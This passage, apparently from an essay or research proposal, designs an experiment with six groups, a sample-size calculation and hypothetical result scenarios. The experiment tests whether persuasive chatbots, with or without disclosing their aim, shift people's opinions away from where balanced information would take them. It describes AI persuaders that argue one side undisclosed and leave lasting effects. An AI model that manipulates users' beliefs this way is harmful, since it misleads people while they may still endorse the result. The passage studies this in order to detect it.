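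2. The researchers randomly assign people to six groups. One group studies a balanced briefing and discusses it with a chatbot that presents both sides. Another chats about an unrelated subject. The other four meet a persuader that argues for or against the claim, with or without disclosing its aim.
3. Everyone rates the claim again.
4. The four groups that met a persuader then get the same briefing and balanced discussion. They rate the claim a third time and say whether they approve of how the persuader influenced them.
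5. A month later, everyone rates the claim once more.

The views of the group that received only balanced information serve as the estimate of what an informed person would think. A small study suggests that a balanced chatbot affects opinions differently enough from a persuasive one to be a useful comparison. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of 27 people changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 9 of 29 who talked with a balanced one.

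The experiment would not need to be unusually large. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned theirs assuming that ratings have a standard deviation of about 24.5 points and that people's first ratings explain 45 percent of the variation in their later ones. Under those assumptions, about 325 people per group, or 1,950 in all, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two groups on one claim. Estimating separate informed ratings for people with different priorities would require more participants.

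The table gives possible results for people who start at 40 and move to 62 after an undisclosed argument for the claim. The "full hearing" column shows where those people end up after step 4.

| Rating with disclosure | Informed rating | Rating after the full hearing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 58 | The persuader moved people to roughly where balanced information would have |
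| 47 | 58 | 58 | Disclosure made people discount good reasons |
| 60 | 35 | 35 | Disclosure gave little protection from a one-sided case, but the other side corrected it |
| 60 | 35 | 50 | The one-sided case still affected people after they had heard both sides |

The last result would be the most worrying, and an endorsement test alone could miss it, because people at 50 would have heard both sides and might sincerely approve of their new view. Only the comparison with people who never talked with the persuader would show that those at 50 were still 15 points from where balanced information alone would have taken them.
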